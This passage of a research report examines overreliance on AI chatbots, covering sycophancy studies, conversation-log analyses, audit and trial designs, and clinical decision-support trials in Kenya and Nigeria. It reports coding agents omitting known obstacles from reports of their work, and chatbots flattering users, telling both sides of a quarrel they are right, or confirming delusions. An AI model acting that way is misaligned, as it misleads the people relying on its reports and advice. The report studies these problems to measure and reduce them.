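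Only the product team can add a feature such as showing one employee that another has checked the chatbot's answer, because training changes only what the chatbot writes.

### One model, different behaviour in different products

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, found that a trained model often behaves differently depending on where people use it. The comparison so far has assumed that its behavior stays the same. They tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the companies' own chat apps and through their application programming interfaces (APIs), which developers use to build other products. A chat app may add a system prompt, safety filters or memory, or pass some questions to a different model.

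The researchers sent each model 1,000 Reddit posts about quarrels that other users had blamed on the writer. GPT-4o judged whether each reply validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's account of the situation. For another 1,000 quarrels, the researchers submitted the story from each side in separate conversations. They counted a model as morally sycophantic when it told each person that they were not in the wrong.

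| Replies classed as sycophantic, all four measures combined | Chat app | Direct access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in their apps than through direct access, by 10 to 18 percentage points. These totals include softened criticism, which may just be tact. Telling both sides that they are right is clearer evidence of a problem, and the models differed sharply in how often they did this. ChatGPT did it more often in its app than through direct access, by 24 percentage points, while DeepSeek did it less often in its app (43% of cases) than through direct access (82%).

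Klem and Peters could not tell which part of each app caused the difference. They repeated every test in the apps three times and got much the same results, so random variation between replies is unlikely to explain the difference. An earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues found a different pattern for open praise. GPT-4o was more sycophantic through direct access than in ChatGPT, and GPT-5 was about the same in both. There is therefore no reliable rule for converting results between direct access and the apps.

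This weakens claims about what training achieves for users when the only evidence comes from direct access to the model. A company could halve a model's sycophancy in its own tests, then lose part of the gain through a system prompt that asks for a warm, supportive tone. DeepSeek's result suggests that a product can also correct a model's faults.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, provides an example of such a correction. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the models' system card, a document in which a developer describes its tests of a model. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol were both more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If an agent is asked to test software and doesn't report that a missing file prevented half the tests from running, the programmer may accept the software as fully tested.

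OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. But the instructions protect only Codex users, while a correction made in training would also reach users of other coding tools built on the same model.

### Which lever suits which harm

| Harm | Lever with better support | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | Model, including its search tool | Moderate |
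| Flattery | Model | Moderate |
| Unsupported citations | Neither, though the model looks more promising | Weak |
| Loss of skill | Product design, including the system prompt | Moderate, mostly from one school trial |

A more accurate model reduces factual errors without requiring users to do anything. Sources help only the minority who open them, and adding friction to every answer often leads users to reject some correct ones. The interface matters most for the errors that remain after training, especially when a mistake would be dangerous and the model can detect that it might be wrong. When the model is confidently wrong, it won't signal uncertainty, so the product has to make the facts easy to check.

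Anthropic's training made Claude flatter less, and a chatbot's verdict can change how people see a quarrel, but none of the studies tested whether training a model to flatter less changes how its users see their quarrels. Still, warning labels were tested fairly on a large sample and did not clearly reduce the influence of flattery, so a company that relied on a label alone would be choosing the weaker option.

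Unsupported citations are hard to fix with either interface design or model training. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who had to read every cited passage still often gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one, so getting more people to open sources would not be enough. It would be better to keep the AI from citing misleading passages, which depends mainly on the model and its search tool.

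Loss of skill is different because correct answers can cause it too. In the Turkish school trial, a system prompt that told the chatbot to give hints largely prevented the harm that the ordinary chatbot did to students' exam results. A developer could also train a model to give hints, but making it more accurate would not help by itself, because students who can count on a right answer have even less reason to work through the problem themselves.

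## What can conversation logs and usage records reveal about overreliance?

Conversation logs can show how often users question a chatbot's answers and what kinds of decisions they hand over to it, but measuring how often users accept wrong answers also requires finding out which answers were wrong.

Suppose the traveller is wrongly told that a power bank can go in the hold and replies, "Thanks. How early should I get to the airport?" The log contains no objection, so the traveller seems to have accepted the answer. But they may have looked up the airline's rule in another tab and packed the power bank in their cabin bag. The log also doesn't mark the answer as wrong, and if it were right, accepting it would be appropriate reliance. Many people read an answer and leave without replying.

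### How often users question an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 chatbot answers together with the message each user sent next. Nearly two-thirds came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The rest came from WildChat, whose users had agreed to let researchers collect their ChatGPT conversations. A language model sorted the users' messages into four categories:

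- Accepting: the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer.
- Checking: the user asked for evidence or confirmation without proposing a different answer, as in "Are you sure?"
- Challenging: the user disputed the answer or offered a correction.
- Not qualifying: the answer contained no claim or recommendation that could be checked, or the user's message did not engage with it.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 messages in the first three categories, a share Biswas and Lin call the scrutiny rate. The other 71.3% does not measure overreliance, because nobody established which answers were correct. A high scrutiny rate could mean that users are careful, that the chatbot is often wrong, or that users often dispute correct answers.

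The labels are also uncertain. One person reviewed 200 messages from each of the first three categories and agreed with 92% of the "challenging" labels, 89% of the "checking" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. If every message wrongly labelled "accepting" had questioned the answer, the true scrutiny rate would be about 40%. No second person labelled the same messages, so it is unclear how well two people would agree on the categories.

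Scrutiny varied greatly between conversations. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges. In the tenth with the most scrutiny, users questioned roughly 70% of answers or more. This group included 14.0% of the conversations about technical help but only 5.2% of those about writing. A company's average scrutiny rate could therefore fall just because more customers had started using its chatbot to write.

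The researchers also searched the answers for appeals to authority, such as references to research, experts or official reports, and found them in 31.9% of qualifying answers. Only 1.33% contained a web address. In a check of about 20 flagged answers, roughly a third did not appeal to authority. Correcting for this lowers the 31.9% to about 21%, which is still 16 times the share with a web address. However, the ChatGPT and Gemini records did not preserve sources that the products displayed separately from the text, so users probably saw more links than the records contain. When users saw no link, a phrase such as "according to official guidance" gave them a reason to trust the answer without a source they could open.

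Users were slightly more likely to scrutinize answers that expressed uncertainty. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after such answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In a rougher analysis, the same ratios were 73% and 86% higher after answers with links. The links may not be the cause, because a user who already doubts a chatbot may ask it for sources and then go on doubting it.

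### Conversations that could distort beliefs or decisions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Their subject, disempowerment, is broader than overreliance. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Researchers can rarely tell from a log what someone values or ends up believing, so the study mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation could disempower the user.

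One Claude model filtered out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked, gives these approximate rates in its own summary:

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
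| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% of those about software. Claude distorted users' beliefs most often by validating what they already thought, and rarely by making things up.

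The rates of severe cases are less certain than they appear. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a moderate case rated as severe would still meet that standard. Moderate cases of belief distortion were about five times as common as severe ones. If the model wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those errors would be about half of the reported severe cases.

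Some users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted, often to a partner or relative, and regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably minimums, since someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude. Most of those who adopted a false belief still held it, so a company that waited for complaints would miss them.

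User ratings are an even worse guide. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements, but not when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. People who rate conversations may differ from other users. Still, a company that treated a thumbs-up as evidence of a good answer would reward some of the conversations it should worry about, as OpenAI may have done with its withdrawn GPT-4o update.

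Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training on human preferences would favour such replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model (also called a reward model) to select the replies it ranked highest. Selecting from a larger number of replies changed the share of disempowering ones little. This suggests that this kind of preference training neither strongly encourages disempowering replies nor eliminates them. The test is indirect because the researchers selected among existing replies instead of training a new model. The model that graded the replies was also inconsistent.

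Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise was sharpest around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months. The new models may have contributed, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, and it isn't possible to tell which from the records.

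### Asking a chatbot to decide

Replies to many personal questions, such as whether to leave a job, can't be marked right or wrong, so *e* and *a* have no clear meaning for them. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, looked instead at how people phrase such questions. Someone who writes "Should I quit my job?" is asking the chatbot to decide, while someone who writes "What should I consider before I quit?" is asking for help with deciding. The researchers call the first kind "oracle" use, which also includes asking the chatbot to interpret someone's behaviour, judge who was in the wrong, or compose a personal message from scratch.

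Researchers used a language model to classify prompts from two public collections, along with 140,834 messages that 52 people donated from their own ChatGPT or Claude histories. The proportion of oracle requests in the donated messages rose fairly steadily from December 2022 to August 2026.

The donors had a poor idea of their own habits. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common type of request. As a group, they ranked asking for a decision fourth, but it came first in their records. This is a good reason to prefer logs to surveys for describing what people do. After seeing their results, 23 donors said they used AI more than they would like, while 25 said they used it about the right amount. (All of them were regular users willing to share their histories, so they may not be typical.)

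The chatbot's behaviour also affects how people ask. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed the messages from the three-week trial of sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. Because participants were randomly assigned a chatbot, its behaviour probably caused the difference. A company that sees such requests increase should consider whether its model is encouraging them.

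An oracle request is not overreliance in itself. Someone can ask a chatbot whether to quit, read its advice and ignore it.

### Behaviour that goes with accepting errors

To connect behaviour with overreliance, researchers need to know which of the AI's answers were wrong. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore instructed a GPT-4 assistant to make specific errors and defend them. Seventy-seven people used the assistant to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarize a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. A browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses.

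In the summary and trip tasks, the researchers measured overreliance by how many of the assistant's errors remained in the finished work. In the ranking task, they compared each person's score with and without the assistant. They then used software to group similar 10-to-60-second stretches of activity and find patterns associated with high or low overreliance.

| Task | More overreliance | Less overreliance |
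|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text |
| Summarizing an article | Scrolled quickly, then copied or pasted a long passage | Read the task page early on and made small, precise edits |
| Ranking items | Went back to the chat for each item | Read the reply, then ranked the items unaided |

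In another pattern from the ranking task, nine people paused, asked the assistant follow-up questions and still relied on it heavily. One participant described arguing with the assistant until "it convinced me". Biswas and Lin's categories would count many such messages as checking or challenging, so people can raise the scrutiny rate and look careful in a log just before they accept an error.

Pasting is linked to overreliance partly because anyone who pastes a paragraph with planted errors and doesn't edit it will keep those errors. With a chatbot that is nearly always right, people who did the same would mostly be copying correct answers. The tasks also had a 15-minute limit, and being rushed or uninterested might have made people paste more and check less. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. They suggest using these patterns to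 trigger help, such as highlighting names and numbers in pasted text, but have not tested whether this works.

### What each signal can and cannot show

Most workplace dashboards count activity. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot dashboard counts anyone who has intentionally used the assistant at least once in the past 28 days as an active user. Someone who checks every answer and someone who checks none can look the same on such a measure. Six signals that record more detail are more useful, though each has gaps.

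Source clicks show that a user opened a page but not why, and they miss anyone who checks the claim elsewhere.

The time a user takes to accept an AI's output is most informative when it is very short. A user who accepts a long contract summary within two seconds cannot have verified it. A long delay is ambiguous, because the user may have been reading closely or doing something else.

Edits show which parts of a draft the user changed but, as in the PaperTrail experiment, not whether the changes corrected anything.

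Copying text from an answer is stronger evidence that a user wanted to use it than not replying is. But the user may have pasted the text into a search engine to check it, or into a document and corrected it there.

An override is a recorded decision that differs from the AI's recommendation, as when a pharmacist enters a different dose. Overrides clearly show that users rejected the recommendation, but not whether they were right to reject it. A low override rate can mean that the AI is accurate or that its users have stopped paying attention.

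Later corrections include a programmer removing AI-written code a week after accepting it and a customer returning to report a mistake. Of the six signals, these come closest to identifying accepted errors. But they arrive late and miss every error that nobody discovers. Some also aren't prompted by errors, such as when a client changes the specification.

All six signals can respond to changes in either the interface or the model:

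| Signal | An interface change that could affect it | A model change that could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Source clicks | Larger links | Citing sources more often |
| Time before acceptance | A forced delay | Longer answers |
| Edits | An editing window beside the chat | Drafts with fewer mistakes |
| Copied text | A "copy" button | Replies written ready to send |
| Overrides | A "reject" button | Fewer errors or more hedges |
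| Later corrections | A message asking how the advice worked out | Fewer errors |

Some of these effects don't reflect the user's judgement. For example, a forced ten-second delay adds ten seconds to the time before acceptance even if the user doesn't think about the answer while waiting.

### Auditing a random sample of answers

A company can estimate *a* and *c* from acceptance records by checking a random sample of its chatbot's answers. Suppose an airline records whether customer-service staff used or rejected each answer from its chatbot. It picks 1,000 answers at random, and baggage experts judge each one without knowing what the staff did.

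The experts find that 60 answers were wrong and 940 were right. Staff had used 45 of the wrong answers and 846 of the right ones. The estimates are then:

- e = 60 / 1,000 = 6%
- a = 45 / 60 = 75%
- c = 846 / 940 = 90%

Staff therefore accepted 45 errors per 1,000 answers. Without the audit, the airline would know only that they had used 891 of the 1,000.

The estimate of *a* is much less certain than the estimate of *c* because it rests on only 60 answers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 84%, while the interval for *c* runs from 88% to 92%. As a chatbot improves, the airline has to audit more answers to find the same number of errors. It could save work by oversampling answers that seem doubtful, such as those with low model confidence scores. It would then have to weight the results to match the full set of answers, or its estimates would mostly describe the doubtful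 ones.

Mistakes by the experts also matter more for *a*. If they marked 2% of the right answers as wrong, they would add about 19 right answers to the 60 wrong ones, and nearly a quarter of the answers marked wrong would be right. A second expert who reviewed every answer marked wrong would catch many of these mistakes with little extra work.

The estimates also depend on an accurate record of which answers people accepted. A public chatbot usually has no such record, and treating silence as acceptance could overstate *a*. If a fifth of the people who seemed to accept a wrong answer had discarded it, the true figure in this example would be 60%, not 75%. A short follow-up survey could help a company estimate how often this happens.

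Repeating the audit can reveal changes that override rates hide. Suppose the airline switches to a better model and audits another 1,000 answers:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rejected | 109 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45 (75%) | 27 (90%) |
| Right answers accepted | 846 (90%) | 873 (90%) |

The override rate fell only slightly, from 10.9% to 10.0%. But the audit suggests that staff now catch only one error in ten, down from one in four, even though they accept fewer errors in total. Each sample contains so few wrong answers that the rise in *a* could be due to chance. Even if a larger audit confirmed the rise, the airline would need a randomised rollout to find out whether the new model caused it.

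## How can a field trial tell an interface effect from a model effect?

A field trial can separate a model effect from an interface effect by randomly giving some users a new model, some a new interface, some both and some neither. Two large studies in Kenyan clinics instead compared a complete AI tool with no tool, so they can't show how much of any benefit came from the model rather than the interface.

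### Four versions of one product

Suppose the airline in the audit example wants to give its customer-service staff a newer model. It also wants a new interface that shows the relevant passage of the baggage policy beside each answer. A two-by-two trial would have four groups, with these invented results:

| | Old model, old interface | Old model, new interface | New model, old interface | New model, new interface |
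|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong (*e*) | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (*a*) | 60% | 45% | 80% | 70% |
| Right answers accepted (*c*) | 90% | 88% | 90% | 88% |
| Accepted errors per 1,000 answers | 60 | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Average time per question | 3.0 min | 3.4 min | 3.0 min | 3.4 min |
| Passengers told the right rule | 92.7% | 93.9% | 95.0% | 95.2% |

(The last row assumes that staff who reject an answer find the right rule themselves 90% of the time.)

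The new interface prevents 15 accepted errors per 1,000 answers with the old model but only 5 with the new one. The new model prevents 20 with the old interface. Making both changes prevents 25, which is 10 fewer than the sum of their separate effects, 35. Statisticians call this difference an interaction.

Most of the interaction arises because a better model leaves fewer errors for the interface to catch. Even if the interface had lowered *a* by 15 percentage points with both models, it would have prevented only 7.5 accepted errors with the new one. The rest arises because the interface lowered *a* by only 10 points with the new model. The bottom two rows are the most useful for the airline's decision. With the new model, the interface adds 24 seconds to every question and helps only 2 or 3 more passengers in every 1,000 get the right rule.

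The airline should be careful when comparing *a* between models, because the models make different mistakes. A rise in *a* from 60% to 80% could mean that staff have become less careful or that the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Differences in *a* between interfaces are easier to interpret, provided that staff in both groups ask similar questions. If *e* differed between two groups using the same model, the interface might have changed what they asked.

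The airline should randomise by user, not by answer, because someone who gets into the habit of checking may keep doing so when the policy passage is missing. If colleagues share tips or copy each other, it should randomise whole teams.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Now suppose the airline runs no trial. It launches the new interface in March, and its supplier updates the model in April. Accepted errors fall from 60 to 35 per 1,000, while *a* rises from 60% to 70%. The interface lowers *a* with either model and prevents between 5 and 15 accepted errors per 1,000. But the interface team wrongly claims credit for the whole drop of 25, and someone else wrongly concludes from the rise in *a* that the new interface has made staff careless.

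Even without a model update, results from different months can differ because passengers may ask different questions in the holiday season and staff gain experience. A trial avoids this problem because all four groups work through the same months. But the airline has to keep the old model running unchanged until the trial ends, which may require an agreement with the supplier. It should also record which model version produced each answer.

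### How many wrong answers a trial needs

Suppose the airline wants to detect a fall in *a* from 60% to 50%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of wrong answers it needs in each arm is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The first bracket depends on the chosen error risk and power, and the second on how much acceptance varies from answer to answer. If 5% of answers are wrong, experts would have to audit about 7,700 answers per arm to find 385 wrong ones.

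This assumes that every wrong answer is independent evidence. But some people check nearly everything and others almost nothing, so twenty wrong answers seen by one person provide less information than twenty seen by different people. With 20 wrong answers per user and a within-user correlation of 0.1, the airline has to multiply the sample by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. It then needs about 1,100 wrong answers per arm, from 56 users, and the audit grows to about 22,000 answers. Auditing more users and fewer answers from each would make the audit smaller. With five wrong answers per user, the airline would need about 540 wrong answers per arm, from 108 users, and roughly 11,000 audited answers.

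A change in the model's accuracy is much easier to detect. By the same formula, showing that *e* has fallen from 10% to 5% takes only about 430 audited answers per arm, before any adjustment for correlation. A small trial can therefore easily detect a model effect and miss an equally valuable interface effect.

A two-by-two trial uses its sample efficiently because every user contributes to both the interface comparison and the model comparison. But detecting a 10-point interaction in *a* takes about four times as many wrong answers as detecting a 10-point average effect, and detecting a 5-point interaction takes about sixteen times as many. Most companies could learn whether an interface helps on average, but not whether it helps less with a better model.

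### Planting errors on purpose

A seeded error is a mistake that a company places in a system's output to see whether users catch it. The company knows the answer is wrong, so it doesn't need an expert to find the mistake. It can also plant the same mistake in the output of both models, which solves the problem of comparing *a* between them. A reliance drill is an exercise in which an organisation uses seeded errors to test whether its staff notice bad AI advice.

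Airport security has long used a similar method, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then learns whether they caught it. Real weapons turn up too rarely for supervisors to measure how well screeners detect them, so the test images provide that measure and also give screeners practice.

If the airline seeded one error in every 100 answers, an employee who received 40 answers a day would see 20 seeded errors in 50 working days. With 56 people per arm, the trial would match the sample above, and the airline wouldn't have to audit 22,000 answers. It would still need a smaller audit to estimate *e* and *c*.

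Seeded errors can give a misleading estimate of *a* if they are unlike the model's own. The experts in *EduPanel* caught large planted errors far more often than small ones, so a company could make its staff look vigilant by planting obvious mistakes. The best errors to plant are ones the model has actually made. The drill can also change the behaviour it measures, since people who know about planted errors may check more. Telling them what they missed may also reduce their overreliance, because feedback made people less reliant on a consistently wrong assistant in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. That makes drills useful as training, but a trial should give every group the same drills and feedback.

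The comparison with airports breaks down on safety. A screener who misses a picture of a gun has not let a gun onto the plane, whereas a nurse who misses a planted dosing error could give a patient the wrong dose. Where a missed error could hurt someone, the organisation needs safeguards:

- Run the drill on past or simulated cases wherever possible.
- If it must use live work, have the software reveal the error as soon as the user accepts it and block the order or message until they have corrected it.
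- Keep drills out of emergencies, and have a second person who knows about each planted error ready to step in.
- Remove the error from the record afterwards, so that no colleague acts on it later.
- Tell staff that drills take place, get an ethics review where patients are involved, and don't punish people for individual misses.

A trial in two Nigerian clinics protected patients in another way. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient and decided the treatment independently, so no AI advice affected anyone's care. This design would also let researchers seed errors in the model's feedback with real patients, although it requires two consultations per patient.

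### Traffic-light alerts at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not physicians. Its AI Consult tool began in 2024 as a button that clinicians could press for a second opinion from a language model. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians used the tool in 47% of consultations between July and September that year.

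Physicians reviewed 1,469 of those consultations and judged that the AI had given potentially harmful advice in 115, or 7.8%. Clinicians seemed to have adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42. Together, these cases give an estimate of *a* for harmful advice of 58% (95% confidence interval about 49% to 67%), and estimates from real work are rare. Some of those clinicians might have made the same mistake without the AI. Follow-up reviews found that no patients were harmed as a result.

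In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that runs in the background. When a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows one of three signals:

- Green is a tick, meaning no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up about a serious problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

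Clinicians make their own decision first, and the AI interrupts only when it detects a serious problem. Clinicians can still ignore a red alert after acknowledging it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. (The paper's totals for the two groups add up to 39,579. The larger figure seems to come from swapped digits in one of those totals.) Penda had randomly given the tool to half of its clinicians. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

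For the other half of the clinicians, the AI ran in "shadow mode", recording its alerts without showing them. The researchers could then compare the share of visits in each group that were "left in red", meaning the AI's last verdict on at least one section was red.

At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), clinicians often ignored red alerts because they didn't know how important they were. Penda then made several changes:

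- Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.
- They revised the instructions to the model to stop unhelpful alerts, such as one about a child's missing blood pressure, which Penda doesn't routinely take.
- Penda coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because a patient might otherwise have collected the medicine before any alert appeared.
- Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others.
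- Clinicians received their own left-in-red rate and saw how they ranked among their peers.

The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who did not. Seasonal changes or a more lenient model would have affected both groups. The fall is therefore good evidence that changes around a model can alter how people respond to it. But Penda made the changes close together, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

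Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. After the changes, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the first month, the reductions had been 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant.

The left-in-red rate measures whether clinicians cleared the AI's alerts, but not whether they were right to. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red verdict on treatment and in 34% of those that ended in green. Almost a third of the red verdicts may therefore have been needless, and a clinician who took a green tick as proof of good treatment would often be mistaken. The study did not test whether ticks made anyone less careful. Once clinicians knew that their managers were tracking the rate, some may have edited their notes to clear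 an alert without changing the patient's care.

### Did patients do better?

A later trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

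Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a clear effect, and they point in opposite directions probably because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics.

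The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They conclude that the tool might prevent as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says that detecting modest effects on hospitalisation or death could take more than 100,000 patients. The outcome that matters most can therefore be too rare to help a company choose between two interfaces.

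The trial's evidence about reliance comes from a review of 1,000 red alerts. Experts rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, and they had rated the advice as safe in at least 634 of those. The main problem with these alerts was probably underreliance, which more friction would not solve.

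Between the two reviews, Penda changed the interface, the instructions and the release of GPT-4o, and the second review covered only red alerts. The fall in potentially harmful advice, from 7.8% of reviewed cases with the earlier version to 4.2% with this one, therefore can't be attributed to any single change. The 2025 study and the trial don't separate the effects either, because each compared the whole package with no tool. A two-by-two trial would be feasible at Penda, since Korom and colleagues designed the tool to work with any general model. Half the clinicians could have the on-request button and half the traffic lights, with each group split between an older and a newer model.

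The result can also depend on who judges the care. In the Nigerian trial, academic physicians who read the notes of 59 selected patients found errors in 63% of the original plans, and that rate fell by about 16 percentage points after AI feedback. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients saw no significant improvement, and neither did the on-site physicians across 450 patients. Health workers reported that the AI helped them give better care in 95% of visits.

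Both Penda studies found better notes, but their reviewers, like the academic reviewers in Nigeria, hadn't met the patients. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the records and not in the care. However, the academic reviewers in Nigeria had more training than the on-site physicians, so their judgement may have been better.

Abaluck and colleagues also found that health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations. The workers were only slightly more likely than chance to follow the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. If the physician's plan counts as the right answer, *c* was barely higher than *a*.

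### When nobody can see the right answer

An audit can establish whether a power bank may go in an aircraft's hold, but in other work the decision prevents anyone from checking whether it was right. If a judge requires an arrested person to pay cash bail, nobody learns whether that person would have offended if released without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a randomised trial can still reveal whether AI advice makes the judge more accurate. Suppose each group has 1,000 similar cases:

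| | Judge alone | Judge with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then offended | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| Released, did not offend | 600 | 590 | −10 |
| Bail set, would not have offended if released | Unknown | Unknown | +10 |

Because the researchers assigned the cases at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released. If 10 fewer of them appear in the second row, 10 more must be in the third. The judge's mistakes are in the first and third rows, so with the AI the judge releases 20 fewer people who offend but sets needless bail for 10 more. That is a net gain of 10 if both mistakes are equally bad. If setting needless bail is more than twice as bad as releasing someone who offends, the AI does more harm than good.

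The researchers applied this to early data from 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula based on age and criminal history recommended bail or release, and judges saw the recommendation in a random half of the cases. Seeing it raised their agreement with the formula from 70% to 75.5% but did not significantly improve their accuracy. A dashboard that tracked only agreement would have shown the increase in reliance but not whether judges' decisions had improved.

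The method can also compare the judge with the formula acting alone, but it can only give a range for the difference, because when the judge sets bail for someone the formula would release, nobody sees what that person would have done if released. Here the range was narrow enough to show that the formula alone would have set needless bail more often than the judges did.

The same reasoning works with four groups, so a two-by-two trial could use it for loans, medical treatment or other decisions where researchers see only the outcome of the option chosen. It requires that the AI affect the outcome only through the human's decision, and that advice on one case not change decisions on later ones. The second condition is doubtful for anyone who uses an AI every day.

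### Effects that change with practice

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they use it. They define four effects, which these invented results from the eighth week of a trial illustrate:

| Staff in week eight | Right decisions |
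|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 80% |
| Using it for the first time | 90% |
| Have used it since week one | 86% |
| Used it until now, then lost it | 76% |

- The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 10 points.
- The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and first-time users, here a loss of 4 points.
- The global effect is the sum of those two, a gain of 6 points.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it. The loss of 4 points here would suggest that staff had become worse at working alone.

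An ordinary trial would show only the 6 points. The company would not learn that the tool had started out more useful, or that staff now did worse without it. The habituation effect alone would not show whether staff had begun to accept everything or to ignore everything. The company would need *a* and *c* to find that out.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. One group always has the AI and another never does. People in a third group start using it at different times, and people in a fourth stop at different times. In a trial of interfaces, the company could introduce and withdraw a forced pause in the same way while keeping the model fixed.

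They also show what can go wrong when a trial randomises each decision separately. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and people with constant access become 20 points more likely to follow it. If the trial shows its advice on a random half of decisions, people develop only half of that habit. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, a long trial would then understate the AI's benefit by 8 points. (The habit is beneficial on average here because the AI is usually right, though it also leads people to accept more of its errors.)

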